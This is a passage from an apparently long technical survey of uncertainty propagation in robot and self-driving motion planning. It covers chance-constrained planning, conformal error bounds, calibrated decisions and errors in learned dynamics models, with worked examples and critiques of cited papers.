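with ω between 0 and 1. Two distance estimates with standard deviations of 3 m give a combined figure of 3 m, whereas the independent formula gives 2.1 m. If the two sources really are independent, covariance intersection wastes this improvement.

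### Linearised covariance

Linearisation uses derivatives instead of running the planner many times. It takes a mean and a covariance matrix and applies the first-order rule from Haralick's work, Σ_out = A Σ_in Aᵀ, to each module in turn, where A is the matrix of that module's derivatives.

Suppose the braking car's speed v is also uncertain, with a mean of 15 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The gap left when the car stops is

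g = 20 − e − v²/12.

An extra metre of overestimate reduces the gap by 1 m, and an extra 1 m/s of speed reduces it by v/6, or 2.5 m. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the gap is 1² × 9 + 2.5² × 1 = 15.25, and the standard deviation is 3.9 m. The mean gap is 1.25 m, so the chance of a negative gap, meaning a crash, is about 37%.

Linearisation takes little compute. If the derivatives have to come from running the planner with slightly different inputs, that takes about one run per state variable, and the matrix products take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. But the derivatives describe the planner only near the mean, and linearisation fails badly for impact speed. With no error, the car stops in time and its impact speed is zero. A slightly different estimate doesn't change that, so every derivative is zero and linearisation predicts an impact speed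 of zero with no variance. The true mean over all approaches is 1.5 m/s, even with the speed known exactly, and the mean over those that end in a crash is 4.5 m/s.

### Moment matching

Moment matching accounts for how a function curves or jumps. It computes the mean and covariance of the function's output and passes on a Gaussian with that mean and covariance. Some functions have exact formulas for both. For others, the unscented transform approximates them by running the function on 2n + 1 chosen inputs, where n is the number of variables (21 runs for a ten-variable state), and taking weighted averages of the results.

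For a mixture of several possibilities with weights wᵢ, means μᵢ and covariances Σᵢ, the matched moments are

μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ and Σ = Σ wᵢ[Σᵢ + (μᵢ − μ)(μᵢ − μ)ᵀ].

The second term in the brackets adds the distance between the possibilities to the spread within each one.

A Gaussian approximates a skewed distribution poorly. The impact speed has a mean of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.4 m/s. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts 27% of its probability on negative speeds, and its 95th percentile is 5.5 m/s, compared with 6.6 m/s for the actual distribution.

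A single Gaussian is a worse approximation when the errors have two peaks. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right of the car's path, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m around each position. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is centred on the path, with a standard deviation of about 2 m. It gives a 38% chance that the pedestrian is within 1 m of the path, when the real chance is about 4 in 10,000. It also gives only a 12% chance that the pedestrian is between 1.5 and 2.5 m to the right, when the real chance is 45%. A planner using this Gaussian would treat the area straight ahead as the most dangerous and might swerve towards one of the places where the pedestrian could be. Keeping the possibilities separate avoids this, but their number can multiply with each module and each object.

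### Chance constraints

A chance-constrained planner looks for the cheapest plan whose probability of failure stays below a limit:

minimise E[J] subject to P(collision) ≤ δ.

The 1% braking rule is a chance constraint in one dimension. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for traffic. Its planner receives several possible paths, or modes, for each nearby vehicle. At each future step of each mode, the vehicle's centre has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ.

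The planner first finds an ellipse that contains the centre with a chosen probability p. This consists of the points y for which (y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ) ≤ β, where β = −2 ln(1 − p). It then enlarges the ellipse to allow for the sizes of both vehicles and keeps its own centre x outside the result. In coordinates rescaled by the covariance, the condition is

dist(Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), Σ^(−1/2)R) ≥ √β,

where R is the rectangle of relative positions at which the two vehicles overlap. There is one such condition for every vehicle, mode and step, and a numerical optimiser searches for a plan that meets them all. Shah and colleagues tried an earlier method that used larger, simpler regions. With several vehicles nearby, those regions often left no feasible plan or made the car too cautious.

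Shah and colleagues' condition is stricter than necessary to keep the collision probability at or below 1 − p, although they call their region the smallest that guarantees this. The other vehicle could be outside the ellipse and still be far from the car. In the rescaled coordinates, every position that would cause a collision lies beyond a straight line at least √β from the mean, so the collision probability is at most Φ(−√β). With p = 95%, √β is 2.45, which limits the collision probability to 0.7% rather than 5%.

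The condition also applies to each step separately. If a plan has ten steps with a 1% collision risk each, the total risk is 9.6% when the errors are independent and 1% when the same error lasts throughout. Correlation over time reduces the risk here because a plan fails if any one step goes wrong. It raised the risk for the braking car, which was safe if any one useful frame gave a low enough reading.

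### Planning over beliefs

The planners described so far take the present uncertainty as given. A robot that will receive more sensor data can also choose actions that reduce it, such as moving the camera to look behind a box. The framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot plans over its belief b, a probability distribution over states. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

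b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum moves the old belief forward through the dynamics, and p(o | s′) gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. A particle filter approximates this with a finite set of weighted states. If the sensor's errors persist but p(o | s′) treats them as independent, the belief becomes overconfident, as it does in a Kalman filter.

Exact planning over beliefs is practical only for small problems, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem by grouping beliefs according to yes-or-no statements, such as whether an object is highly likely to be within a given distance of some point. The planner finds action sequences by assuming that each action will have a convenient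 outcome, then simulates them and records how often each outcome occurs. Finally, it solves the small decision problem that results. The method ran on a real robot that had to find objects in clutter and on another that worked beside a person.

For a simulated mobile robot, Curtis and colleagues use a low-level controller that receives the whole distribution of the robot's possible positions. It rejects movements that would cause a collision from any of these positions, including some that look safe and efficient from the most likely one.

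In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) keep a short list of likely states instead of a full probability distribution over states. A vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) gives a probability for each fact about the scene, such as whether a shelf is clear. Their algorithm multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of each complete state and discards impossible states, such as those with one object in two places. It then adds the most likely states to the list until their total probability reaches a threshold. The planner looks for a plan that works from every state in the list. If no such plan exists, the algorithm shortens the list until one does.

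In a simulated block-stacking task, planning from the single most likely state succeeded in 16.7% of cases, and planning from the list succeeded in 32.6%. In a task of rearranging groceries, success rose from 70.7% to 80.0%. Both parts of the method were necessary for the gain in block stacking. When Azran and Keren used a weaker set of rules for discarding impossible states, the success rate was 16.2%, no better than with a single state. A method that used the full rules but left every doubtful fact open succeeded in 16.8% of cases.

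Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the model's mistakes about different facts are independent, but poor lighting could easily cause several mistakes at once. Azran and Keren tested this with artificial errors that affected several facts together. The lists still contained the true state in 84% to 98% of cases, but some were more than four times as long as they would have been with the correct joint probabilities. In the worst condition, the most likely state was right in only 3.8% of the grocery cases. The artificial errors were correlated across facts in one image, but not over time.

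### Uncertainty passed between learned modules

When the downstream modules are also neural networks, each one has to accept a distribution as input. McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that engineers should quantify the uncertainty of each component's output and pass it to the next component, because mistakes spread from one to the next. They proposed doing this with Bayesian deep learning, which puts a probability distribution over a network's weights and so produces a distribution over its outputs.

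Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza (2022), in *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation*, built such a pipeline for a simulated drone that flies through gates. The perception network compresses a camera image into ten numbers, and a control network turns these into four velocity commands. With dropout switched on, the perception network produces 32 versions of the ten numbers for each image. Each version goes through five separately trained control networks, which gives 160 predictions for each command.

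When two gates were in view, the predicted distributions for sideways speed and turning rate had two peaks. Averaging could then send the drone straight ahead, between the gates. Arnez and colleagues therefore also tried a selection rule. It picks the control network whose output depends least on which of the 32 versions it receives, and takes the command from a peak of that network's distribution. They counted the gates passed, out of a maximum of 32, in two runs on each of six tracks:

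| Design | Gates passed, smaller displacement of gates | Gates passed, larger displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 160 predictions, selection rule | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| 160 predictions, averaged | 19.8 | 9.2 |
| Same, but no dropout in perception | 17.7 | 6.0 |
| One perception sample, five control networks, averaged | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| 32 perception samples, one control network that outputs no uncertainty | 8.3 | 5.0 |
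| One perception sample, one control network that outputs uncertainty | 15.2 | 4.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from how the drone uses the distribution. Dropout in the perception network adds two or three gates, while replacing the average with the selection rule adds 9 to 14. Some of that second gain may come from flying more slowly, because the selection rule also chooses the lowest predicted forward speed, which gives the drone more time to correct its course. Arnez and colleagues did not test the lower speed separately.

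In a self-driving car, the uncertainty also has to pass through the forecasting module. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, observed that forecasting networks usually take only the tracker's most likely position for each vehicle, although many trackers also compute a covariance. They added the covariance as an input to an existing network, Trajectron++, but this alone did not change the forecast's uncertainty. The training loss rewarded high probability at the recorded future position, so the ideal forecast was an extremely narrow distribution centred there. They therefore added a second loss term, which penalises the distance between the forecast and a Gaussian with the tracker's covariance, centred on the recorded position. The network predicts a Gaussian over controls such as acceleration and steering rate, and linearised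 dynamics convert this into a covariance for position.

Ivanovic and colleagues tested the change on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, using tracks from a real detector and tracker. If a forecast is calibrated, the region within three standard deviations should contain the vehicle's true position 99% of the time. For forecasts three seconds ahead, the region contained it 21% of the time with Trajectron++ and 67% with the new version, which was still far too confident. The average error in final position fell from 3.66 m to 3.09 m. The tests did not include a planner, so they don't show how much better a car would drive.

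Shah and colleagues connected each of three forecasters to the chance-constrained planner described above, in nuPlan, a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. The first was Trajectron++. The second was HAICU, a version of Trajectron++ that also receives the detector's probabilities for each object's class, such as car or cyclist. The third assumed that every vehicle would keep its present velocity. The table gives the results for forecasts eight seconds ahead. The negative log-likelihood is high when a forecast gave low probability to what happened, and a higher driving score is better.

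| Forecaster | Average position error, best of five samples | Negative log-likelihood | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 1.95 | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 1,720 | 0.72 |
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 3.29 | 0.55 |

HAICU had the largest position error but the best driving score. Shah and colleagues conclude that for this kind of planner, the quality of the predicted distribution matters more than the accuracy of the predicted position. The constant-velocity forecaster doesn't fit that explanation, since it had by far the worst log-likelihood and still scored well above Trajectron++. Calibration error, which they measured directly, was almost the same for all three forecasters, between 0.13 and 0.14.

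The experiment is also weak evidence for passing class uncertainty forward. The nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU received none during the driving test. Its advantage must come from training on a different dataset that included them, or from some other difference between the two trained networks.

Shah and colleagues also multiplied all the predicted covariances by a constant before the planner received them. HAICU's score was 0.77 with the covariances cut to a third, 0.73 with no change and 0.64 with a fivefold increase, each with a standard error of about 0.04. They interpret this as a sign that HAICU's forecasts are too cautious. But the planner's strictness could produce the same pattern. With p = 95%, perfectly calibrated covariances could shrink to 45% of their size before the limit on collision probability at each step rose to the nominal 5%.

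## Error bounds that hold with a stated probability

An engineer who knows a limit on the perception model's errors can ensure that the braking car stops in time without knowing how those errors are distributed. If the model never overestimates the distance by more than 4 m, the car will always have room to stop if it brakes when the estimate falls to 18.75 + 4 = 22.75 m. In general, the planner accepts only actions that are safe in every state within the error bound.

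No learned perception model has a useful error bound that always holds, so engineers use bounds with a stated probability of failure. The bound in the 1% braking rule came from a Gaussian distribution with a known standard deviation. Conformal prediction computes a bound from test data without assuming a particular distribution.

### The conformal recipe

Suppose an engineer wants a bound that fails in at most 10% of new environments. The engineer collects 99 calibration environments that played no part in training and gives each one a score, such as the model's largest overestimate there in metres. The bound is the 90th smallest score. With N scores and a failure allowance of ε, it is the score with rank

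⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

counting from the smallest and rounding the rank up to a whole number.

A new environment brings the number of scores to 100. If the environments are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% probability of ranking 90 or lower, which puts it within the bound. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so the bound holds even for a poor model, though it will be large. The method needs at least 9 environments for a 10% allowance, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the required rank is higher than N and the only valid bound is infinite.

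The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 environments per set, one set in a hundred gives a bound that holds in fewer than about 82% of new environments. Using a higher-ranked score as the bound reduces this risk. With 400 environments and a 15% allowance, the basic recipe takes the 341st smallest score, but taking the 357th makes the bound hold in at least 85% of new environments for 99% of calibration sets.

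The 90% is also an average over environments. If a fifth of a robot's runs are at night, a bound that holds in every daytime run and half of the night runs has 90% coverage.

### One bound for a whole run

The probability that an error bound holds throughout a run depends on how errors are correlated between frames. If the bound holds in 99% of frames and the frames are independent, it holds throughout a 100-frame run with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each error lasts for a whole run, the probability is 99%. Coverage of 99.99% per frame would give at least 99% for the run however the errors are correlated, but it would take at least 9,999 calibration frames, and consecutive frames from one drive are too similar to count separately. The usual solution is to score each run, or each environment, by its largest error, so that a bound on the score applies to every frame.

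Bounding the largest error in a run gives a larger bound, sometimes larger than the danger justifies. For runs of 100 frames and Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 m, the 90% bound on overestimates is 3.8 m if one error lasts for the whole run. If each frame has an independent error, the bound is 9.2 m, because the largest of 100 draws is usually far out in the tail. But the braking car is much safer with independent errors, and a bound on the largest error can't account for this.

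### When the planner changes what the robot sees

Exchangeability also fails once the robot plans its routes using the bound. Suppose an engineer drives a robot through furnished rooms, compares the detector's boxes with the real furniture and calculates how much to enlarge the boxes. The larger boxes close some gaps between chairs, so the robot takes different routes and sees the chairs from angles that were rare in the calibration data. Recalibrating on the new routes changes the enlargement, which changes the routes again. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift.

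Their solution is a score that does not depend on the route. In each calibration room they run the detector from a fixed sample S of robot states, and find the smallest enlargement that works from all of them:

Uᵢ = min q such that Xᵢ ⊆ X̂ₛ,ᵢ(q) for every s in S.

Xᵢ is the space that obstacles occupy in room i, and X̂ₛ,ᵢ(q) is the space inside the boxes predicted from state s, with each side moved outwards by q. Only obstacles visible from s count, and the planner treats hidden areas as unknown. Conformal calibration, using the stricter rank that allows for an unlucky calibration set, gives one value of q for all new rooms. Because the score is set by the worst state in the room, it also covers any route through those states, whichever planner chooses it.

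For 99% of calibration sets, a 15% allowance guarantees that the robot will collide in at most 15% of new rooms. The guarantee assumes that the new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, that obstacles stay still, that the robot's position and speed are known, and that the planner never puts the robot in a state where a collision is unavoidable. It covers only the sampled states, which Dixit and colleagues use for both calibration and planning. A view from between two sampled states could have a larger error.

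Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper with the same title, calibrated a pretrained detector on 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs. The calibration enlarged every box by 0.75 m on each side, which would block many passages if the robot relied on one frame. The robot therefore treats a spot as occupied only if every frame so far has marked it occupied. This is safe because the bound covers all the frames in a room together. In a room where it holds, every frame's boxes contain the obstacles, so their overlap does too. If the bound covered only single frames, each new frame would add to the risk of marking a real chair as free space.

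### Safety gains and completion rates

The robot did not collide in any of 100 new simulated rooms. In one comparison, it reached its goal in 90% of the rooms and marked some occupied space as free in 7%. Mei and colleagues also tried a rule of thumb that enlarges a box more when the detector is less confident. With this rule, the robot reached its goal in 97% of rooms but collided in 3%, and it marked some occupied space as free in 67%.

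A conformal method that averaged over states, instead of covering the worst one, gave an enlargement of only 0.05 m. It marked occupied space as free in 54% of rooms, and the robot collided in 14%. When the planner put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal, the method marked occupied space as free in 64% of rooms, and the robot collided in 2%. Mei and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that a larger shift leads to more collisions, but collisions fell. A missed chair causes harm only if the robot goes where the chair is, and a bound on missed chairs doesn't account for where the robot goes. This is one reason a 15% allowance can result in no collisions.

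The hardware tests used a four-legged robot and real chairs. At an average of 0.4 m/s, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of 30 room layouts, but it collided in half of them when using the averaging method. At 1.5 m/s, it collided in 3 of 15 layouts and reached the goal in 8. With the averaging method, it collided in 10 and reached the goal in 5. Three collisions in 15 layouts is a 20% rate, above the 15% allowance, but a true rate of 15% would produce three or more collisions about 40% of the time. The guarantee did not strictly apply to the hardware tests, because the calibration rooms were simulated and the slower tests used four to eight chairs.

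Mei and colleagues reduced the excess caution in two ways. One was to fine-tune the detector on some of the 400 rooms, with a loss that mainly penalises leaving part of an obstacle outside its box. With the rooms split evenly between fine-tuning and calibration, the boxes were enlarged by 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and only 100 for calibration, the smaller calibration set required a stricter rank, the enlargement rose to 0.93 m, and the robot reached the goal in 76% of rooms.

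Mei and colleagues also replaced the boxes. The sides of a box run parallel to the walls, so a box around a chair standing at an angle has empty corners, and with rotated chairs the enlargement rose to 1.10 m. Their new network predicts the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. The robot treats a point as occupied if its predicted distance is below a threshold, which the conformal recipe now sets. The resulting occupied region follows the shape of a chair more closely. The goal-reaching rate improved by 40% according to the paper's results and by 46% according to its abstract, with no loss of safety.

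### Keeping the robot where the bound is valid

Instead of covering every state the robot might visit, an engineer can stop it from visiting states where the perception model is unreliable. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, do this for a robot that has a map of the obstacles and uses images to work out its own position. (In *Perceive With Confidence*, the robot knows its position but not the obstacles.)

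A network estimates part of the state, such as position and heading, from each image, and an estimator adds what a single image cannot show, such as speed. Chou and colleagues bound the network's error only inside a "trusted domain" around the training data. One of their bounds is the largest training error near the planned path plus an allowance for the gaps between training images. The allowance depends on how fast the error can change between states.

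They then use contraction theory, which studies systems whose trajectories move closer together over time. Let d_c be the robot's distance from its planned path and d_e the error of its state estimate, both on scales that the method chooses. With primes for rates of change, simplified forms of their inequalities are

d_c′ ≤ −λ_c d_c + L d_e + w_c

d_e′ ≤ −λ_e d_e + w_e.

The controller shrinks the distance from the path, d_c, at rate λ_c, and the estimator shrinks the estimation error, d_e, at rate λ_e. L is the controller's sensitivity to a wrong estimate, w_c bounds disturbances to the motion, and w_e combines such disturbances with sensor noise and the bound on perception error. If w_c and w_e stay constant, d_e settles at or below w_e/λ_e, and d_c at or below (w_c + L w_e/λ_e)/λ_c. In the simulated car, λ_c is 2.5, λ_e is 0.6 and L is 3.28, so each extra unit of w_e can add 1.7 units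 to the estimation error and 2.2 to the distance from the path.

These limits define a tube around the path. The planner builds a route from short trial movements and rejects any movement whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain. It may therefore take a longer route to stay where perception is accurate.

Chou and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car, a flying robot and an arm. In all 400 runs, the robot and its estimate stayed inside the computed tubes. When the planner ignored the trusted domain, the car left its tube in 90 of 150 runs. The arm had to estimate the orientation of an object in its gripper to within 0.1 radians on each of three angles. It succeeded in all 100 runs when the planner could move the object into better view, and in 7 when the arm stayed still.

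Chou and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the robot reaches the goal without a collision, provided that the estimated constants, including the error bound, are valid. But the constants are estimated from samples, and the estimation method overestimates the true values with the chosen probability only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The conformal guarantee holds for a finite calibration set, but not for any particular room. Chou and colleagues also require noiseless training images and known limits on disturbances, and they say that using worst-case disturbances is one source of excess caution.

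In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020), Dean, Matni and colleagues had worked on a simpler version of the problem, using a learned map from sensor data to control linear systems safely. In related work, Dean and others use control barrier functions, which give each state a number that is positive when the robot is safe. The controller chooses commands that keep this number from falling below zero, with an extra margin for measurement error. Chou and colleagues object that these barrier methods either assume a simple sensor or need the whole state from a single observation, which rules them out when speed has to be estimated over time.

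### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which estimates the perception model may output in each true state. The engineer proves that the controller is safe for every estimate the contract allows, and separately checks that the model's estimates meet the contract. For the braking car, the contract, unlike a single bound, could be strict only where an error can cause a crash. It could allow any underestimate, and any error at 60 m, but no overestimate above 1.25 m when the obstacle is 20 m away or less. The car would then start braking no later than 18.75 m from the obstacle.

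The proof about the controller can be exact, but the evidence about a neural network is usually statistical and has the same difficulties as other bounds. Mei and colleagues note that Sun, Yang and Mitra, in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), measure errors for a fixed distribution of states, so the result can become invalid when the controller changes that distribution. They also note that verification by Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), which replaces the vision system with a safe approximation, gives no guarantee in new environments. The correction method of Miao and colleagues likewise combines a proof about the car with a test of how often the computed set contains the true state.

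### Calibrating the decision

A bound on the estimate makes a robot cautious about every large error, including errors about a pedestrian it will never meet. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, calibrate the robot's behaviour directly, without building a prediction set. They give the planner one adjustable number, λ, which runs from cautious to aggressive. After each step t, the robot observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates

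λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the target loss and η is the step size. A loss above the target makes the robot more cautious, and a loss below it makes the robot bolder. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss over t steps is exactly

ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

The average can therefore stay well above the target only if λ keeps falling. Lekeufack and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the system is "eventually safe". There must be a setting λ_safe such that, whenever λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than ε, whatever happens in the world. The average loss over t steps, for t of at least K, is then at most

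ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

With ε = 1%, λ₁ − λ_safe = 1, η = 0.1 and K = 10, this limit is 21% after 100 steps and 1.2% after 10,000. The data can come from any distribution, or even from an adversary, so the result holds under closed-loop shift. But it assumes that some setting is safe whatever the pedestrians do, and in a crowd there may not be one. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the theory to several agents with barrier-function controllers, and its bound requires the same assumption.

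The guarantee applies to the long-run average loss, not to any one step or run. An average loss of 1% over 10,000 steps allows 100 steps with the maximum loss, which could all be consecutive. This is acceptable for a robot that picks items from a conveyor belt, where a failed grasp does little harm and the next item soon arrives, but not for one that could collide with a person, because later safe steps do not make up for a collision. In simulations of the conveyor belt task, Lekeufack and colleagues set a target of 5% failed grasps. Their method met the target by adjusting the belt speed, and performed as well as a method that was given the best speed for that target in advance.

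They also tested a simulated robot that had to cross a recorded scene full of pedestrians. Here a larger λ makes the robot more cautious by increasing the reward for keeping away from people. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. The comparison method resized prediction sets around each pedestrian as errors occurred, and the planner avoided those sets.

| Method | Step size η | Time to goal | Average distance | Collision |
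|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated decisions | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | yes |
| Calibrated decisions | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | no |
| Calibrated decisions | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | no |
| Prediction sets | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 4.6 m | yes |
| Prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | yes |
| No avoidance of people | – | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | yes |

Calibrating the decision was faster, and it avoided collisions for most step sizes. But the run with a step size of 50 met the 2 m target comfortably and still hit someone. Average distance is a weak measure of safety, since even the robot that ignored people averaged 4.1 m, and the theorem covers only the average. These results come from a single video, and the recorded people could not step aside. When the prediction sets grew so large that no path was left, the robot stopped and people sometimes walked into it.

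Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version for robots that can do calibration runs first. Each run counts as a success or a failure. With 99 runs and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the engineer chooses the most aggressive λ at which the robot fails in at most 9 runs. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its chance of failure is at most 10%. The engineer scores each λ by running the robot at that setting, so the score includes the effect of λ on what the robot sees. This requires a simulator that can replay every run at many settings. The proof also assumes that a more cautious robot never does worse in any run, which is false for a robot that stops in the path of a crowd.

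### Which sets serve the user best

An engineer can keep the prediction sets but choose their shape to reduce the largest weighted sum of squared errors inside them. For the cutting tool described earlier, squared errors have a weight of 100 in depth and 1 along the groove. If the two errors are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1, a square with 90% coverage extends 1.95 in each direction, and the largest weighted sum inside it is 384. A rectangle that extends 1.70 in depth and 2.54 along the groove also has 90% coverage, but its largest weighted sum is 294.

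In *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024) train a network to find such shapes. At each training step, they use part of the data to set the size of the sets by the conformal procedure. For each remaining example, they find the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over the set and compute that decision's loss under the true outcome. They then adjust the network to reduce this loss, accounting for how each adjustment changes both the set's size and the decision. A final calibration on held-out data guarantees that the set contains the truth with the chosen probability, on average over exchangeable cases.

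In battery storage and investment problems, the method performed better than training and calibrating separately. To keep the optimisation tractable, it assumes that the cost is linear in the unknown quantity and that the costs and constraints are convex in the decision. Obstacle avoidance breaks the convexity assumption, because passing an obstacle on either side can be safe while the average of the two paths hits it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence for robot navigation.

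Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask what kind of user should want a prediction set at all. Someone who wants the lowest expected cost is better served by calibrated probabilities, and should act as if they were correct. Kiyani and colleagues consider a user who wants a limit on the cost that holds with high probability. They work with utility, but in terms of cost the condition is

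P[J(s, a(o)) ≤ ν(o)] ≥ 1 − α,

where a(o) is the action after sensor data o and ν(o) is the promised limit. The user wants the average limit to be as low as possible. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best action rule and limit always come from a suitably designed prediction set, combined with the action whose worst cost over that set is lowest. Their algorithm builds such sets from any predictive model and meets the condition with a finite calibration set, if the data are exchangeable.

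In the van example, the model puts 90% probability on a distance of 45 m and 10% on 35 m. If the car always faces this situation and α is 10%, a set containing only 45 m has enough coverage. Driving on has no cost at 45 m, so the car drives on with a promised cost limit of zero and hits the van one time in ten. This user gives up the much lower expected cost of braking. If α is 5%, the set must include 35 m and the car brakes. The prediction set does not show how bad the excluded outcomes are, so the engineer has to allow for their severity when choosing α.

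Kiyani and colleagues tested their algorithm on medical diagnosis and recommendation, where the possible answers form a list. Yeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend such methods to continuous quantities, which for a robot include the position and speed of every obstacle.

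## Errors in learned dynamics models

Even if a robot knows its present state exactly, its planner has to predict the result of each action it might take. Where engineers can't write down the physics, as when a robot arm pushes a toy truck that may roll, they train a dynamics model to predict the next state from the current state and action. The planner repeatedly feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, which produces a predicted path called a rollout. It then chooses the actions whose rollout scores best. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning when the robot also uses experience to improve the model and its own behaviour.

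### How a small error grows

Suppose the braking car's dynamics model predicts a deceleration of 6.6 m/s² when the true value is 6 m/s². Over one step of 0.1 s, the predicted position is wrong by only 3 mm, which would look very good in a test of one-step accuracy. But over a full stop from 15 m/s, the model predicts a stopping distance of 17.05 m instead of 18.75 m. If a planner used this model to stop the car 1.25 m short of the obstacle, the car would start braking 18.3 m away and hit the obstacle at 2.3 m/s.

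How fast prediction error grows over a rollout depends on the system. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error ε, the total after n steps is ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). With ε = 1 cm and 20 steps, the total is 9 cm for L = 0.9, 20 cm for L = 1 and 57 cm for L = 1.1. A pendulum falling away from upright has L above 1, while a cart rolling to rest in a dip has L below 1. New sensor data removes the accumulated error each time the robot replans, but the planner still uses the whole rollout to choose its next action.

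Optimisation adds a further bias because it favours plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 action sequences that all have a true cost of 10, and the model's cost predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest prediction will be about 7.5 on average. The planner picks that sequence, but the robot still incurs a cost of 10. With 10,000 sequences, the lowest prediction falls to about 6.1, so a more thorough search makes the prediction for the chosen plan less accurate. When the true costs differ, the planner can choose a worse plan over a better one because the errors make its predicted cost lower. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in learned controllers, which can exploit a model's errors during training.

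### An exact formula for the value error

For a fixed decision rule π, let V(s) be the expected total discounted cost from state s. With a finite number of states, V and the step costs C are vectors, and P is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The cost from any state is the cost of the present step plus the discounted cost from the next state, so

V = C + γPV.

A learned model has its own matrix P̂ and, with the same step costs, predicts V̂ = C + γP̂V̂. Subtract the first equation from the second, then add and subtract γPV̂:

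V̂ − V = γP̂V̂ − γPV = γ(P̂ − P)V̂ + γP(V̂ − V).

Moving the last term to the left and inverting gives

V̂ − V = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V̂.

The factor (P̂ − P)V̂ is the model's error in the average value of the next state. It is large only where the model shifts probability between states with different values. The inverse (I − γP)⁻¹ equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, which counts how often the robot will visit each state, with later visits discounted. A model error therefore matters only if it occurs in a state the robot will reach and changes the predicted value of the next state.

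Suppose γ = 0.9 and, in one state, the model wrongly shifts a probability of 0.1 from one possible next state to another. If both next states have a value of 10, the error from one visit is 0.9 × 0.1 × (10 − 10) = 0. If one has a value of 10 and the other 0, the error is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. A test of the predicted probabilities would give the model the same score in both cases. If the robot has only a 1% chance of being in that state five steps from now, the error of 0.9 shrinks to 0.01 × 0.9⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 0.005.

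The older "simulation lemma" gives a bound that ignores these differences. In the version that Wei and colleagues quote, the error in total reward is at most

√2 γ R_max √ε / (1 − γ)²

when the robot follows the same rule that collected the data. R_max is the largest reward per step, and ε is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the true and predicted distributions. A Gaussian prediction whose mean is off by 0.14 standard deviations has a divergence of 0.01. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then 12.7, but two totals can't differ by more than 10 anyway. The bound justifies training for accuracy, since it goes to zero as the model becomes exact, but it can't tell an engineer which of two imperfect models to use.

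A value error is not yet an excess cost, because an error that raises the predicted cost of every plan equally does not change the choice. Let π̂ be the rule that looks best under the model and π* the best rule in reality. Since V̂(π̂) ≤ V̂(π*),

V(π̂) − V(π*) ≤ [V(π̂) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π*) − V(π*)].

The chosen rule's true cost exceeds the best rule's by at most the amount the model underestimates the chosen rule's cost plus the amount it overestimates the best rule's. The model is likely to underestimate the chosen rule's cost because the planner selects rules with low predicted costs.

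### From an uncertain model to a distribution of costs

An ensemble of dynamics models can show how uncertain a rollout is. PETS (Chua and others, 2018) uses an ensemble of networks that each output a mean and a variance for the next state. For each candidate action sequence, the planner starts many simulated copies of the robot, called particles, from the current state. At each step, it draws each particle's next state from one network's predicted distribution. The particles' total costs are a sample from the cost distribution, and PETS scores the action sequence by their mean.

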